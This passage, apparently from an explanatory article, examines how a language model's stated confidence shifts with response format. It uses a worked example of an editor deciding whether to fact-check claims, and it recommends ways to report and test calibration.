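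However, a round number from a model is a poor sign that the estimate is rough. GPT-5.2 gave round numbers nearly every time on Dai and Wang's 0–100 scale, so their roundness gave readers almost no information. Intelligence analysts and the IPCC rate the quality of the evidence on a separate scale, which lets them distinguish a 50% chance for a fair coin from a 50% chance for a new company they know very little about. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

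### When 75% becomes 4 in 5

Suppose an editor uses a model to draft short factual claims. Checking a claim costs $22 in staff time, and publishing a false one costs $100. If the claim has probability $p$ of being true, the editor should check it when

$$100(1-p) > 22, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.78$$

The model gives one claim a 75% probability of being true. The expected cost of publishing it unchecked is $25, so the editor checks it. If the editor had asked "How many out of five claims like this would be true?", the model might have given "4 in 5" as its answer. The expected cost would then have seemed to be $20, and the editor would have published the claim without checking it.

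This can happen even if the model's estimate stays the same. A count out of five can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so the model correctly rounds 75% to 80%, and that rounding changes the decision.

If 75% is the right probability, skipping the check costs an extra $3 on average. That's trivial for one claim but adds up to $3,000 for a thousand. With a gap of 5 points, the loss per decision can't be more than 5% of the loss from an error, but that is still a lot when the error is a wrong drug dose.

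Someone can also influence the result by choosing the format, without making any of the model's answers false. A company that wanted to advertise less checking could ask for counts out of five. Claims with estimates between 70% and 78% would all become "4 in 5" and go unchecked. If the model answered in words, the editor couldn't apply the threshold at all, because "likely" in the American intelligence table covers 55% to 80%.

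A simple solution is to ask the model for a percentage once and have ordinary software convert it into other formats, such as "3 in 4" for 75%. This guarantees that the formats agree, though it doesn't make the original 75% any more accurate.

### How to report a model's probabilities

A report of a calibration result should state the response format and, if the model expressed its confidence in words, how those words were converted to numbers. In Tian and colleagues' test of Claude 2 on science questions, the same words looked badly or well calibrated depending on the conversion. Reporting only the better figure would mislead a user who doesn't know how often the model had been right when it used each word.

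Developers should also test several formats on the same questions. A test in one format would have missed the disagreement that Li and colleagues found between Jev's yes-or-no and three-way answers. They should run the questions more than once in each format, since some of the difference between formats could be random. If users will apply a threshold, it would help to report how many answers cross it when the format changes. In the editor's case, that count would be more informative than a small difference in ECE.

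When a model uses a word, it should usually add a number. Budescu and colleagues' study in 24 countries gives good evidence for this, and the Japanese results suggest that numbers are especially important in translation. The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that the model should also explain what the number refers to. A model could say, "This is likely to be correct. I'd put it at about 75%, meaning that roughly 75 of 100 answers I give with this confidence should be right." That is long for a chat, so an interface could show the explanation only once. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, so developers should test such a sentence on users before assuming that it helps.

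For important claims, it's also worth asking the model for the probability that the claim is false, preferably in a separate conversation. GPT-5's probabilities that a claim was true and that it was false added up to almost 100% when its earlier answers were in the same conversation, so asking for both together may hide an inconsistency. Suppose the model gives the editor's claim a 75% chance of being true and, when asked separately, a 35% chance of being false. The second answer implies a 65% chance of being true, and averaging the two gives 70%.

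This check requires one more question and can show that an estimate is less stable than it looks. It won't detect overconfidence that is equal in both answers.
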